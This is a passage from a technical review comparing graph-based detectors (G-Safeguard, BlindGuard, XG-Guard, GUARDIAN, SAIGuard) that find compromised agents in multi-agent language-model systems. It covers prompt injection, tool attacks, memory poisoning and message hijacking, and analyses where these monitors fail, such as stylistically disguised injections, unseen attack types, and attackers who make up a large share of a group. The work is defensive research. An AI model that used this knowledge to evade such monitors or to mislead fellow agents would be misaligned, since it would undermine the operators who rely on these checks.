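| 65 | 50.77% | 11.54% |
| 80 | 22.81% | 2.19% |

The defence helped at every group size. Part of the high ASR at 65 agents was present at the start, when it was 9.62% without the defence and 6.92% with it. In three of the five groups the ASR was 0% before the agents exchanged any messages, which suggests that the ASR excluded the attackers.

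This is good evidence that a classifier trained on small groups can work on larger ones. An agent's immediate connections may not change much as the group grows, so if each agent in a group of 80 hears from only a few others, its connections could resemble those in the training data. A hub receiving messages from 79 others would differ more from the training data.

### An attack missing from the training data

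In these experiments, Wang and colleagues changed the model, the shape and the size of the group, but did not test the classifier on a kind of attack that was absent from its training. Miao and colleagues did. They trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory poisoning, using CSQA questions. The table compares its AUC with that of a version trained on memory poisoning itself, and with BlindGuard, which trains only on normal conversations:

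| Shape | G-Safeguard, trained on this attack | G-Safeguard, trained on prompt injection | BlindGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 94.67% | 59.56% | 73.33% |
| Tree | 93.78% | 60.44% | 78.67% |
| Star | 96.44% | 64.00% | 75.56% |
| Random | 95.56% | 60.44% | 78.22% |

Without training examples of memory poisoning, G-Safeguard's ranking of the agents was not much better than guessing. One plausible reason is that a prompt-injection attacker argues for an answer it was given, while an agent with a poisoned memory draws its answer from passages it treats as true. The poisoned agent's messages may therefore read much more like those of an honest agent with bad information.

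The effect on the ASR was smaller than the drop in AUC might suggest. After three rounds in the chain, the ASR was 26.67% with no defence, 19.00% with the wrongly trained G-Safeguard and 9.00% with BlindGuard. In the random graph, the two detectors tied at 13.33%, despite an 18-point gap in AUC. Miao and colleagues always cut off the three most suspicious agents, because they knew exactly three were malicious. Cutting off any three agents closes some of the routes an attack can take, so even a poor detector would probably have lowered the ASR.

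The developers of a rival method ran this test, and they had an interest in showing that supervised training generalises badly. The test covers only one pair of attacks, in one direction, on one set of questions. But the drop was 30 points or more in all four shapes. The change of attack was fairly mild, and a real attacker could depart much further from the training data. An operator who relies on G-Safeguard should therefore assume that its published scores apply only to the kinds of attack it has been trained on.

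### Later tests and newer detectors

Retraining a detector on each new attack can make it worse at its earlier work. *GRAD* (2026), a graph-based attack detector for language-model agents, keeps frozen copies of earlier versions and adds a small specialist module for each new task, so it doesn't repeatedly overwrite one shared model. It uses features of the graph to choose which specialist to apply, and it runs in milliseconds, before an agent's action takes effect. This design addresses changes in the agents' tasks, but not new types of attack on a familiar task.

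Attackers can also hide better without changing the type of attack. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote prompt injections that copied the format and style of harmless queries, and tested tool attacks and memory poisoning. Their agents ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. When the agents worked in synchronised rounds, G-Safeguard's AUC was still between 90.64% and 94.32%, but it wrongly flagged 20% to 26% of the sound agents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attackers caught (1 is best), was between 0.69 and 0.74. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.3, so protection in any one run could be far better or worse than the average.

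The results were much worse when agents started work whenever a task reached them instead of in shared rounds. G-Safeguard's F1 fell to between 0.41 and 0.46, and it flagged almost half of the sound agents. Xu and colleagues attribute such failures to delayed and outdated messages, which make the graph differ from those in training. They too were promoting a competing detector, AcMAS, which uses the models' internal activations instead of the graph and scored at least 0.92 in both settings. But many practical systems do not run in fixed rounds, so a classifier trained on round-by-round graphs needs testing with the timing of the system it will monitor.

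*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods and does not introduce a new detector, although two of the researchers also worked on AcMAS. It tests the methods on errors that agents made, with no attacker involved, while solving puzzles modelled on an escape room. Some of the models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, were much newer than those in the original G-Safeguard tests. About a fifth of the 17,180 labelled actions were errors. G-Safeguard reached an AUC of 83% with full labels and 80% when only 5% of the errors had labels, so it may not need a large labelled collection. The best method that trained only on correct actions reached 70%.

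XGBoost (88%) and random forest (86%), two standard methods based on decision trees, scored higher than G-Safeguard with full labels. They used a table of features such as token counts and text embeddings. Honest errors may leave clues in these features that a deliberate attacker would avoid, so the ranking might not hold for attacks. Still, the result means that a high score from a supervised graph network is not, on its own, evidence that the graph was needed.

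Ma and colleagues also examined chains of errors in which one mistake led to others. The detection rate of supervised methods was 12 percentage points higher for errors in the middle of a chain than for the same kinds of error in general. The first error in a chain was generally harder to catch. If attacks behave similarly, a classifier will often detect one only after the harm has begun to spread, and may flag an infected agent before the source.

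## Detectors trained only on normal traffic

A supervised detector needs labelled attacks, and most operators have few or none. Real attacks are rare and often disguised, as Miao and colleagues point out, and attackers keep changing their methods. Labelling is also slow. In one earlier project, TRAIL, marking the faults in a log of agents' work took about 115 minutes. Assuming a wage of $20 an hour, Ma and colleagues estimated the cost at $38 per log for TRAIL and about $9 for another project, Who&When. Deliberate attacks would probably take longer to label than the accidental faults in those logs, because attackers try to make their messages look normal.

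Recording ordinary conversations is comparatively easy. An unsupervised detector learns from them what honest agents usually write to each other, then scores each agent by how far it departs from that. Because it trains without attacks, it does not depend on having seen a particular kind of attack before. But it can miss an attacker that behaves normally and flag an honest agent that behaves unusually. The anomaly detector in *Skynet* (2026) models both meaning and structure to find anomalies in whole workflows.

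### General graph methods

Finding the odd node in a graph is an older problem, familiar from fraud detection and social networks. Miao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both compared their detectors with three general methods:

- DOMINANT (2019) compresses the graph and then rebuilds it. It assumes that unusual features get lost in the compression, so a node that it rebuilds badly is suspicious.
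- PREM (2023) learns to match each node with its neighbours and treats a poor match as suspicious.
- TAM (2023) measures affinity, meaning how similar a node is to its neighbours. It also removes some links, so that an anomalous node cannot hide among ordinary ones.

DOMINANT, PREM and TAM did about as well as guessing on prompt injection with the commonsense questions in CSQA. In tests by Miao and colleagues, AUC across the four graph shapes was 38% to 47% for DOMINANT, 51% to 57% for PREM and 45% to 57% for TAM. The attackers used the same links as everyone else, so the pattern of links did not distinguish them. They also discussed the same question in similar words, and differed mainly in the answer they argued for. Pan and colleagues add that general methods assume one pattern of normal behaviour for all conversations, whereas what counts as normal here depends on the question.

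The results for tool attacks support this explanation. An instruction to collect someone's personal details has little to do with the rest of the conversation. DOMINANT reached 85% to 89% on these attacks, and PREM reached 86% to 94%. The general methods can therefore find an agent that goes off topic, but not one that stays on topic and gives a wrong answer.

DOMINANT did worse than guessing on memory poisoning with CSQA, at 36% to 40%. Perhaps the poisoned agents drew on similar false passages and wrote similar responses, which would be easier to rebuild than the more varied responses of the unpoisoned agents. A detector that fails this way does harm because the system cuts off the wrong agents. When Pan and colleagues repeated the test in a star network, the attack success rate was 26% without a defence and 49% with DOMINANT.

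### BlindGuard: training on invented anomalies

BlindGuard has no real attacks to learn from, so Miao and colleagues invent some. They start from the three lists described earlier, which hold an agent's own embedding, its neighbours' and the whole system's:

$$h_i^{\text{own}} = x_i, \qquad h_i^{\text{near}} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \hat{A}_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad h_i^{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k$$

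Here $x_i$ is the embedding of agent $i$'s response, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the weight of neighbour $j$, and $N$ is the number of agents. A small neural network turns the three lists, joined end to end, into one shorter list, $z_i$.

For training, Miao and colleagues take a normal conversation, pick some of the agents at random and add noise to their embeddings:

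$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha \lVert x_i \rVert \cdot \frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i \rVert}, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The last fraction is a random direction, and $\lVert x_i \rVert$ is the length of the original embedding, so $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to that length. In the picnic example, an agent writing about food has the embedding (1, 0). If $\alpha = 0.8$ and the push points towards transport, the embedding becomes (1, 0.8), and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.78. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a random direction is almost always nearly at a right angle to the original, and the similarity for the same $\alpha$ is typically about 0.78 too.

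The size of the push matters, but it doesn't need precise tuning. On CSQA prompt injection in a random graph, AUC was 52.4% with $\alpha = 0.03$, which leaves the embedding almost unchanged, and 62.7% with $\alpha = 10$, which adds enough noise to nearly obscure it. For $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.8, AUC stayed between 72.9% and 75.1%. Miao and colleagues used 0.8 throughout.

The network then learns through a contrastive loss. The loss for an agent is small when the agent's list $z_i$ is similar to the lists of agents with the same label (untouched or corrupted) and different from the lists of agents with the other label. Miao and colleagues preferred this to an ordinary classifier, which might have learned to recognise the noise itself.

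In use, BlindGuard adds no noise. An agent's suspicion score is its average similarity to all the agents, with the sign reversed:

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

An agent that resembles the group gets a low score, and one that stands apart gets a high score.

The synthetic anomalies are not very realistic. A real attacker writes meaningful text, while shifting an embedding in a random direction probably produces one that no sensible text would have. Miao and colleagues describe the noise in an appendix as taking account of meaning, but the direction in their formula does not depend on meaning. The training probably helps mainly by teaching the network to place normal agents close together, so that almost any deviation is detectable.

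### BlindGuard's results

The tests used GPT-4o-mini agents, three of which were malicious. Each cell gives the lowest and highest AUC across the chain, tree, star and random graph (in per cent):

| Attack | DOMINANT | PREM | TAM | BlindGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 38.22–47.11 | 50.67–56.89 | 45.33–57.33 | 74.67–85.78 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 57.33–62.67 | 43.11–48.89 | 49.33–64.44 | 83.56–86.22 |
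| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 67.56–69.78 | 53.33–69.78 | 46.22–68.44 | 59.55–75.56 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 84.63–89.33 | 85.78–93.78 | 52.00–71.11 | 79.56–93.78 |
| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | 64.00–65.33 | 61.33–62.22 | 49.78–66.22 | 76.89–89.33 |
| Memory poisoning, CSQA | 36.44–40.44 | 64.44–70.22 | 51.11–61.33 | 72.89–76.44 |

BlindGuard beat the general methods by a large margin on the multiple-choice questions and on PoisonRAG, but on tool attacks at least one of them matched or beat it in every shape. Its AUC is above 80% in only 11 of the 24 combinations of attack and shape in Miao and colleagues' table, although they write that it comes close to the supervised G-Safeguard in most cases, with an AUC above 80%.

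Miao and colleagues say they calculate the AUC from BlindGuard's fixed quota of three flags. The published values are consistent with an AUC computed from the flags alone, over 60 conversations between eight agents. If so, an AUC of 80% means that BlindGuard caught three quarters of the attackers, while picking three agents at random would catch 37.5% of them.

BlindGuard's weakest results were on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where its AUC was 69.33% in the chain, 59.55% in the tree, 70.22% in the star and 75.56% in the random graph. DOMINANT did better in the tree, at 68.44%. Miao and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake that may explain these results. On a question about how likely a boy is to have to hand in his homework, BlindGuard missed some malicious agents that stayed on the subject and raised plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework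 too. It also flagged sound agents that made an extra assumption or set out the calculation in an unusual way. Both mistakes could be common in mathematics, where a wrong solution may differ from a right one by a single number and two honest solutions can look quite different.

Poor detection does little harm on GSM8K because the attack barely spreads there. The attack success rate after three rounds was 10–14% without a defence and 6–8% with BlindGuard. On tool attacks, BlindGuard reduced the rate much more, from 40–48% to 13–18%.

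These reductions in attack success rate overstate how well BlindGuard finds attackers. With agents arranged in a chain, under prompt injection on CSQA, BlindGuard lowered the rate from 42.33% to 23.67%. DOMINANT lowered it to 30.33% and TAM to 27.33%, each achieving well over half of BlindGuard's reduction, although both distinguished attackers from benign agents only about as well as guessing. In one star-shaped conversation, BlindGuard flagged the hub, which was benign. The mistake still protected the group, because a malicious outer agent could reach the others only through the hub.

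In conversations without an attack, BlindGuard did as little harm as G-Safeguard, with accuracy on CSQA between 88.3% and 90.0%. It added about two seconds to three rounds that took roughly half a minute.

Ma and colleagues independently tested detectors on escape-room puzzles. DOMINANT scored highest of the methods trained only on correct actions, at 70%, and TAM scored 42%. BlindGuard was also tested, so it presumably scored no higher than 70%. Methods trained without labels were often worse at detecting errors that ruined a puzzle than harmless errors. If the same holds for attacks, unsupervised detectors may be worst at detecting the most harmful ones.

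### XG-Guard: the conversation as its own reference

Pan and colleagues designed XG-Guard to adapt to the topic. It compares each agent with the average of that agent's current conversation, so an agent discussing fractions is compared with a different average from one discussing fox hunting.

XG-Guard does this in two streams, one for whole responses and one for tokens. With $h_i^s$ for the numbers that represent agent $i$'s response after the graph step, the reference and the score in the sentence stream are

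$$p^s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^s, \qquad s_i^s = \mathrm{dist}(h_i^s, p^s)$$

The token stream works the same way. Its reference $p^t$ is the average of the agents' average tokens, and an agent's score $s_i^t$ is the average distance of its tokens from $p^t$.

XG-Guard is also trained only on normal conversations. Its network learns to match each agent to the average of its own conversation and not to the average of another conversation picked at random, which stands in for an attack. This imitates an agent that talks about something else better than one that argues for a wrong answer, and XG-Guard does score highest on tool attacks and PoisonRAG and lowest on CSQA prompt injection. However, its high scores on GSM8K show that it can also detect some attackers that stay on the subject.

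XG-Guard then combines the streams. It first rescales both sets of scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then computes

$$s = \hat{s}^s + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s}^s, \hat{s}^t)\cdot \hat{s}^t$$

The covariance is positive when the two streams tend to rank the agents in the same order, negative when they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose one of five agents is malicious. The sentence stream scores it 2 and the others −0.5 each, while the token stream scores it −2 and the others 0.5 each. Averaging the two scores would give every agent 0 and hide the attacker. The covariance is −1, so XG-Guard reverses the token scores before adding them to the sentence scores, and the attacker gets 4 and the others −1 each.

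Such disagreements can arise when a few striking words pull the token average towards the attackers, which makes the sound agents look distant. The tests with plain averaging suggest that this happens often. On tool attacks, averaging reduced AUC to about 48% in all four shapes, not just the tree. On GSM8K, AUC fell from at least 97% to about 61%. On PoisonRAG, it stayed at 96% or above, so the streams there must mostly have agreed.

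When the two streams disagree, the formula always follows the sentence stream. If the sentence stream ranks the agents wrongly and the token stream ranks them correctly, XG-Guard reverses the token stream's ranking, which increases its confidence in the wrong answer.

The same calculation gives each token a score, which serves as the explanation for a flag. The score is the token's distance from the token average $p^t$ multiplied by the covariance. When the covariance is positive, the highlighted words are therefore those that differ most from the rest of the conversation, whether or not they are harmful. When it is negative, the words closest to the average score highest, on the assumption that the attackers' messages dominate that average.

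Pan and colleagues repeated the tests that BlindGuard had gone through, again with GPT-4o-mini and three flags per conversation. The table gives AUC in per cent, with BlindGuard's range over the four shapes in the same runs:

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random | BlindGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 87.11 | 89.78 | 91.11 | 90.67 | 75.11–83.56 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 95.11 | 92.00 | 92.89 | 92.89 | 81.33–84.44 |
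| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 97.78 | 97.33 | 97.33 | 98.67 | 55.99–74.22 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 99.56 | 99.56 | 99.11 | 98.67 | 80.44–94.22 |
| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | 99.56 | 99.11 | 98.67 | 99.56 | 75.56–87.11 |
| Memory poisoning, CSQA | 90.67 | 92.89 | 96.00 | 95.56 | 71.11–78.22 |

XG-Guard had a higher AUC than BlindGuard in all 24 cases, and it came close to G-Safeguard on the last four attacks in the table. On CSQA prompt injection, its AUC was 87.11% in the chain and 89.78% in the tree, so the paper's claim of an AUC above 90% in all settings is not quite true.

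A higher AUC did not always mean a lower attack success rate. On memory poisoning with CSQA in the star graph, XG-Guard reduced the attack success rate to 0.67%, compared with 12.33% for BlindGuard. But on CSQA prompt injection in the random graph, the rate was 25.00% with both, although XG-Guard's AUC was more than 15 points higher. On GSM8K in the star graph, the rate was 11.67% with XG-Guard and 10.33% with BlindGuard. Finding more of the attackers helps little when agents make many mistakes on their own or the attack hardly spreads.

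There are two reasons for caution about these scores. The BlindGuard and XG-Guard papers share three researchers and use the same staged attacks, so the second set of results does not independently confirm the first. The two sets also disagree in places. On memory poisoning with CSQA in the chain, TAM lowered the attack success rate from 26.67% to 13.33% in the BlindGuard paper but raised it from 21.33% to 38.00% in the XG-Guard paper, with an AUC slightly above 50% both times.

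The other reason is that Pan and colleagues used different training settings for different attacks. For instance, the weight on the mismatched pairs was five times as large for memory poisoning with CSQA as for PoisonRAG. Choosing these settings by AUC would require labelled attacks, which the method is supposed to do without. An operator facing an unknown attack would have to fix the settings in advance, which might lower the scores.

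### GUARDIAN: learning during the conversation

Zhou and colleagues train GUARDIAN on the conversation it is checking, so it does not need a collection of clean conversations either. After each round, GUARDIAN learns from all the rounds so far, removes the agent with the highest suspicion score, and leaves that agent out of later training.

Its network handles time separately from the links. The two graph layers work within a round. A Transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, then weighs the earlier rounds and combines them with the current one. GUARDIAN rebuilds the latest round from the result, and it trains by reducing

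$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{links}} + \text{a penalty for keeping too much detail}$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt embedding and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{links}}$ measures errors in the rebuilt links. The penalty forces the network to keep only broad patterns, so that it should rebuild an unusual response badly.

In these debates, each agent seems to have read all the others' answers. If the graph links everyone to everyone and also counts each agent as its own neighbour, the graph layers give all the agents in a round the same numbers, as happened to the food group in the picnic example. GUARDIAN could then rebuild only one common response for the whole group. It would in effect measure each agent's distance from the average, which doesn't require a graph network, and remove whichever agent was furthest away.

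Zhou and colleagues also present a theorem that they say limits how far errors can build up between agents. One step of the proof appears to be backwards. It assumes that a compressed version of one agent's message reveals at least as much about another agent's message as the original does, but compression cannot add information. In any case, compressing the detector's copy of a message does not change what the agents send each other.

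The main tests were run three times, using four agents without separate roles and 100 questions from each of several collections. In one attack, a randomly chosen agent was malicious from the first round. In the other, the attacker altered every message on its way to one agent between the first and second rounds. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct with GPT-4o. DyLAN selects agents and stops once they agree, and has no defence against attacks. MATH consists of competition problems. In FEVER, the agents must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it.

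| Attack and questions | Plain debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN, current round only | GUARDIAN, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious agent, MMLU | 70.2 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Malicious agent, MATH | 45.2 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| Malicious agent, FEVER | 22.2 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Altered messages, MMLU | 78.2 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.7 |
| Altered messages, MATH | 51.1 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
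| Altered messages, FEVER | 23.5 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 38.6 |

GUARDIAN and DyLAN both did far better than plain debate, although DyLAN doesn't try to find attackers. With GPT-4o, their scores differed by at most 2.5 points under these two attacks, so most of the gain over plain debate with that model seems to come from consulting fewer agents and stopping early. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on MATH, the difference was larger, at 8.6 points with a malicious agent and 12.6 with altered messages.

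Using all the rounds instead of only the current one raised answer accuracy by about one percentage point, but it could lower accuracy in larger groups. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on MATH and no attacker, the all-rounds version's accuracy fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while the current-round version's rose from 49.3% to 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as consistent performance across group sizes.

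They also report detection rates between 66.92% and 94.74%. A round counts as a success if the removed agent was anomalous, and earlier rounds carry more weight. One of the published cases shows that an agent counts as anomalous even if it made an honest mistake. The highest rates, all above 91%, were on FEVER, where undefended GPT-3.5-Turbo agents got fewer than a third of the answers right, so even removing an agent at random would often have counted as a success. The rate also doesn't reflect that a system that removes an agent every round will remove sound agents from a conversation that has no attacker and no errors.

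### When the attackers are not a small minority

BlindGuard, XG-Guard and GUARDIAN all take the group's behaviour as normal, so they need most of its members to be benign. Pan and colleagues state this assumption, and their tests come close to violating it, with three attackers in what appear to be groups of eight.

A simple case shows how close. Suppose that all sound agents have the same embedding and all attackers share another, a distance $D$ away. With $m$ attackers among $N$ agents, the average lies a fraction $m/N$ of the way towards the attackers, so

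$$\text{sound agent's distance} = \frac{m}{N}\,D, \qquad \text{attacker's distance} = \frac{N-m}{N}\,D$$

With one attacker among eight agents, the attacker is seven times as far from the average as a normal agent. With three attackers, each is 1.67 times as far. With four, the detector cannot tell attackers from normal agents, and with five it flags the normal agents.

BlindGuard's score behaves in the same way. If agents on the same side have a similarity of 1 and agents on opposite sides a similarity of $c$, an attacker's score exceeds a sound agent's by

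$$\frac{N-2m}{N}\,(1-c)$$

For a group of eight, this gap is three times as large with one attacker as with three.

Real agents write different texts, which can make a minority of attackers look more normal than the sound agents if the attackers' own texts are similar enough. Sound agents may reason in different ways, while attackers who follow the same instructions may write almost the same thing. Suppose that three attackers have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to five sound agents. If the sound agents have a similarity below 0.5 to one another, BlindGuard's formula makes the attackers look more normal than the sound agents.

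Sound agents must also still be in the majority when the detector runs. An infected agent that repeats a falsehood pulls the average towards the attackers, as a malicious one does. If three attackers convince two of the five sound agents, the other three become the outliers. In the star network on CSQA, with no defence, the attack success rate was already 33% after one round and 50% after three. Miao and colleagues intend BlindGuard to run right after the agents' first answers, before those answers spread, when the assumption is safest.

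Larger groups can make the task easier. BlindGuard lowered the attack success rate on PoisonRAG from 29.51% to 5.57% with 20 agents and from 20.92% to 3.76% with 50. Miao and colleagues write that all their test scenarios had exactly three malicious agents. If that includes the tests with 20 and 50 agents, attackers made up only 15% and 6% of the groups, and the results are weak evidence of how well BlindGuard would work in a large group where a third of the agents were malicious.

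An operator would not normally know how many attackers there are. Miao and colleagues tried flagging every agent above a fixed score instead of always flagging three. This made little difference in the chain and the tree, but on memory poisoning with CSQA, the attack success rate rose from 9.33% to 15.67% in the star and from 8.67% to 15.00% in the random graph. Flagging only two agents when three were malicious also raised the attack success rate, by two to seven percentage points in what appear to be the MMLU runs.

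GUARDIAN starts with an easier case, one attacker among four agents, but each time it removes a benign agent, the attacker becomes a larger share of the group. After one such mistake the attacker is one of three agents, and after two it is one of two. Comparing each agent with the group then can't show which of the two is malicious.

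## Checking a message before it is delivered

The detectors described so far examine what agents have already written, which can be too late. If an injected instruction makes an agent email a customer's address to a stranger, a detector can flag the agent afterwards but cannot recall the email. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, similarly argues that blocking a message early may prevent a change to shared data that is difficult to undo.

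If agents work in synchronised rounds, an operator can check all the answers from one round and cut the flagged agents' links before any agent reads those answers in the next. This can stop a false claim from reaching any sound agent. If agents run one after another, as in the version that Wang and colleagues describe, several of them may read the claim before the round ends. In both cases, the check comes after the malicious agent has used its own tools.

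Shi and colleagues designed SAIGuard to check a message before its recipient reads it, whether the message comes from outside the system or from another agent.

### How SAIGuard works

SAIGuard keeps a numerical copy of the communication graph. Each agent $i$ has an embedding $h_i$ of its role, memory, tools and past exchanges. When a message $M_r$ arrives for agent $r$, SAIGuard attaches the message's embedding to that agent and a list of zeros to all the others:

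$$x_i^{(0)} = h_i \,\|\, m_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} f(M_r) & i = r \\ 0 & i \neq r \end{cases}$$

The sign $\|$ joins two lists end to end, and $f$ is the text encoder, in this case a small model called Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

A GNN then spreads the message through the copy:

$$x_i^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\mathrm{AGG}\{x_j^{(l-1)} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\right)$$

Here AGG pools the numbers that represent agent $i$'s neighbours, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. Each of the $L$ layers simulates one round of conversation. The experiments used two layers, although the agents talked for three rounds after their first answers, so the simulation leaves out the last round.

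The formula has no term for an agent's own numbers. If the formula is applied literally, the message would leave its recipient after one layer, and a message to the last agent in a one-way chain would disappear from the simulation. The code may avoid this by counting each agent as its own neighbour, which is common in graph networks.

After the last layer, a pooling function combines the agents' states into one system state, $g$. A decoder then tries to reconstruct each agent's state, and pooling the reconstructions gives a reconstructed system state. Training uses only benign conversations and minimises

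$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\lVert \hat{g} - g\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i^{(L)}\rVert^2$$

where the hats mark reconstructions and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the system state. Because the decoder has practised only on normal traffic, it should reconstruct the effects of a hostile message badly. SAIGuard flags a message if the error for the system or for any single agent is above a threshold.

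### Setting the threshold

Shi and colleagues collect the errors from benign conversations, separately for agents and for the system, and set each threshold at

$$\tau = \text{median} + k \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the errors from their median. If the errors follow a bell curve, multiplying MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, so the default $k = 3$ corresponds to three standard deviations.

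Suppose that seven benign messages produced errors of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40. The median is 11. The distances from it are 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 29, and their median is 2. The threshold is therefore

$$11 + 3 \times 1.4826 \times 2 \approx 19.9$$

A new message with an error of 30 would raise an alarm. If the threshold were the mean plus three standard deviations, the single error of 40 would push it up to about 46, and the new message would pass. However, with the lower threshold, SAIGuard would also have flagged the benign message with the error of 40.

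With eight agents and one system state, a benign message is checked against nine thresholds. If reconstruction errors follow a bell curve, it has about a 0.13% chance of crossing each one, so roughly 1.2% of benign messages would cross at least one. The real rate could be higher, because Shi and colleagues calibrate the thresholds on the same conversations they used to train the decoder, and a network usually reconstructs its training data better than new data.

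In tests on PoisonRAG, SAIGuard caught 99.01% of the harmful messages, and 98.36% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be much lower if attacks were rare. For example, if one message in a thousand were harmful and SAIGuard wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. Raising $k$ reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Shi and colleagues got the most stable results with $k$ between 2 and 4.

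### Results by attack

The main tests used eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attack instances per conversation. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the chain, tree, star and random graph:

| Defence | Prompt injection, GSM8K | Tool attack, InjecAgent | Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | Hijacking, MMLU | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.26 | 54.06 | 51.16 | 13.99 | 34.62 |
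| BlindGuard | 12.50 | 28.10 | 39.77 | 0.78 | 20.29 |
| G-Safeguard | 9.38 | 18.09 | 39.65 | 2.32 | 17.36 |
| XG-Guard | 9.06 | 17.51 | 38.99 | 0.46 | 16.51 |
| SAIGuard | 8.49 | 9.62 | 3.36 | 0.00 | 5.37 |

Memory poisoning accounts for four fifths of SAIGuard's lead over XG-Guard, and much of that may be due to how the ASR was counted. Shi and colleagues define the ASR as a share of questions, but most of their rates for memory poisoning are multiples of 1/320, which would fit eight agents answering 40 questions each. If the ASR counts every agent's answers, it includes those of the three malicious agents, which would bring it to 37.5% on their own by repeating the attacker's answer. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard all ended near that figure, between 35.21% and 42.45% in every network shape. It would be surprising if XG-Guard had failed to find the attackers here, because it ranked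 attackers almost perfectly on PoisonRAG in its developers' own tests.

SAIGuard could go below 37.5% because it replaced the malicious prompts it detected with benign ones, which turned the attackers into ordinary agents. It also checked the instruction to mislead the group, which is probably easier to recognise than the plausible answer an agent writes after reading it, the only text the other detectors had. Checking the instruction helps when the hostile text arrives as a message, but not when an attacker runs an agent on another computer, because SAIGuard could check only what that agent sends.

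Tool attacks give a fairer comparison, since ASR there counts only agents that were not attackers. SAIGuard's ASR was a little over half of XG-Guard's. SAIGuard and XG-Guard were nearly level on the mathematics problems, where G-Safeguard did better than SAIGuard in the star graph (7.09% against 10.19%) and the random graph (7.54% against 8.93%). SAIGuard also had a lower ASR than XG-Guard in groups of 20, 50 and 80 agents.

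### Hijacked messages

In the hijacking test, the attacker intercepted messages between uncompromised agents and replaced them with malicious ones. SAIGuard reduced the ASR to zero in all four network shapes, but the other methods left little room for improvement. Even the general graph methods, DOMINANT, PREM and TAM, brought it below 5%, and XG-Guard's 0.31% in the star and the random graph would be one answer out of 320.

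The older detectors stop a hijacked message by cutting off its apparent sender, even though that agent isn't responsible for the attack. SAIGuard discards the message and asks the sender to write it again. Accuracy differed little, at 88.96% with SAIGuard and 88.14% with BlindGuard, an older detector. Every agent in this test was answering the same question, so the group could lose one with little effect. A team would lose more if the agent cut off were the only one with information the others needed, such as a bus timetable.

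SAIGuard looks for unusual messages and does not compare what the sender wrote with what the recipient is about to read, so "the bus leaves at ten" could pass even if the sender wrote "nine". Its error score also doesn't show whether someone altered the message or the sender was malicious from the start. Authentication is a more direct defence against tampering. In *MESA*, a study of which links to protect, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) note that authentication can establish who sent a message and that it arrived intact, but not that the sender is uncompromised or the content true. A graph-based check is therefore most useful for authentic messages with harmful content.

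### What the pilot can show

SAIGuard's motivation is the pilot described earlier, in which no single agent deviated by more than 3.00% but the system deviated by 51.78%. Shi and colleagues measure deviation as

$$\mathcal{D}(s) = \frac{\lVert s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{normal}}\rVert}{\lVert s_{\text{normal}}\rVert}$$

Suppose the system's state is the average of six agents' states, each of length 1. No agent's state moves by more than 0.03, so the average cannot move by more than 0.03. If the normal states point the same way, their average also has length 1, and the system deviates by at most 3%. If they point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$, and the limit rises to about 7%. A deviation of 51.78% requires an average no longer than $0.03/0.5178 \approx 0.058$, so the normal states would have to cancel almost completely. That is unlikely,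 because six agents working on the same task should produce texts with fairly similar embeddings.

Another way of combining the states could produce the gap, but Shi and colleagues do not say which method they used in the pilot. For SAIGuard, they mention only a pooling function that ignores the order of the agents. A function that enlarges small changes would produce amplification even if the agents had not. The pilot also lacks a comparison between two normal runs, which would show how much the states vary without an attack.

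### Can a graph network predict what language models will do?

A language model may accept a message, refute it or ignore it. In *NetSafe*, agents accepted plausible falsehoods but almost always recognised stereotypes as bias. SAIGuard's training does not teach its network to distinguish these responses, because the loss compares simulated states with reconstructions of those same states, never with what real agents did after reading the message. Shi and colleagues do not compare the simulated states with real agents' behaviour in their tests either.

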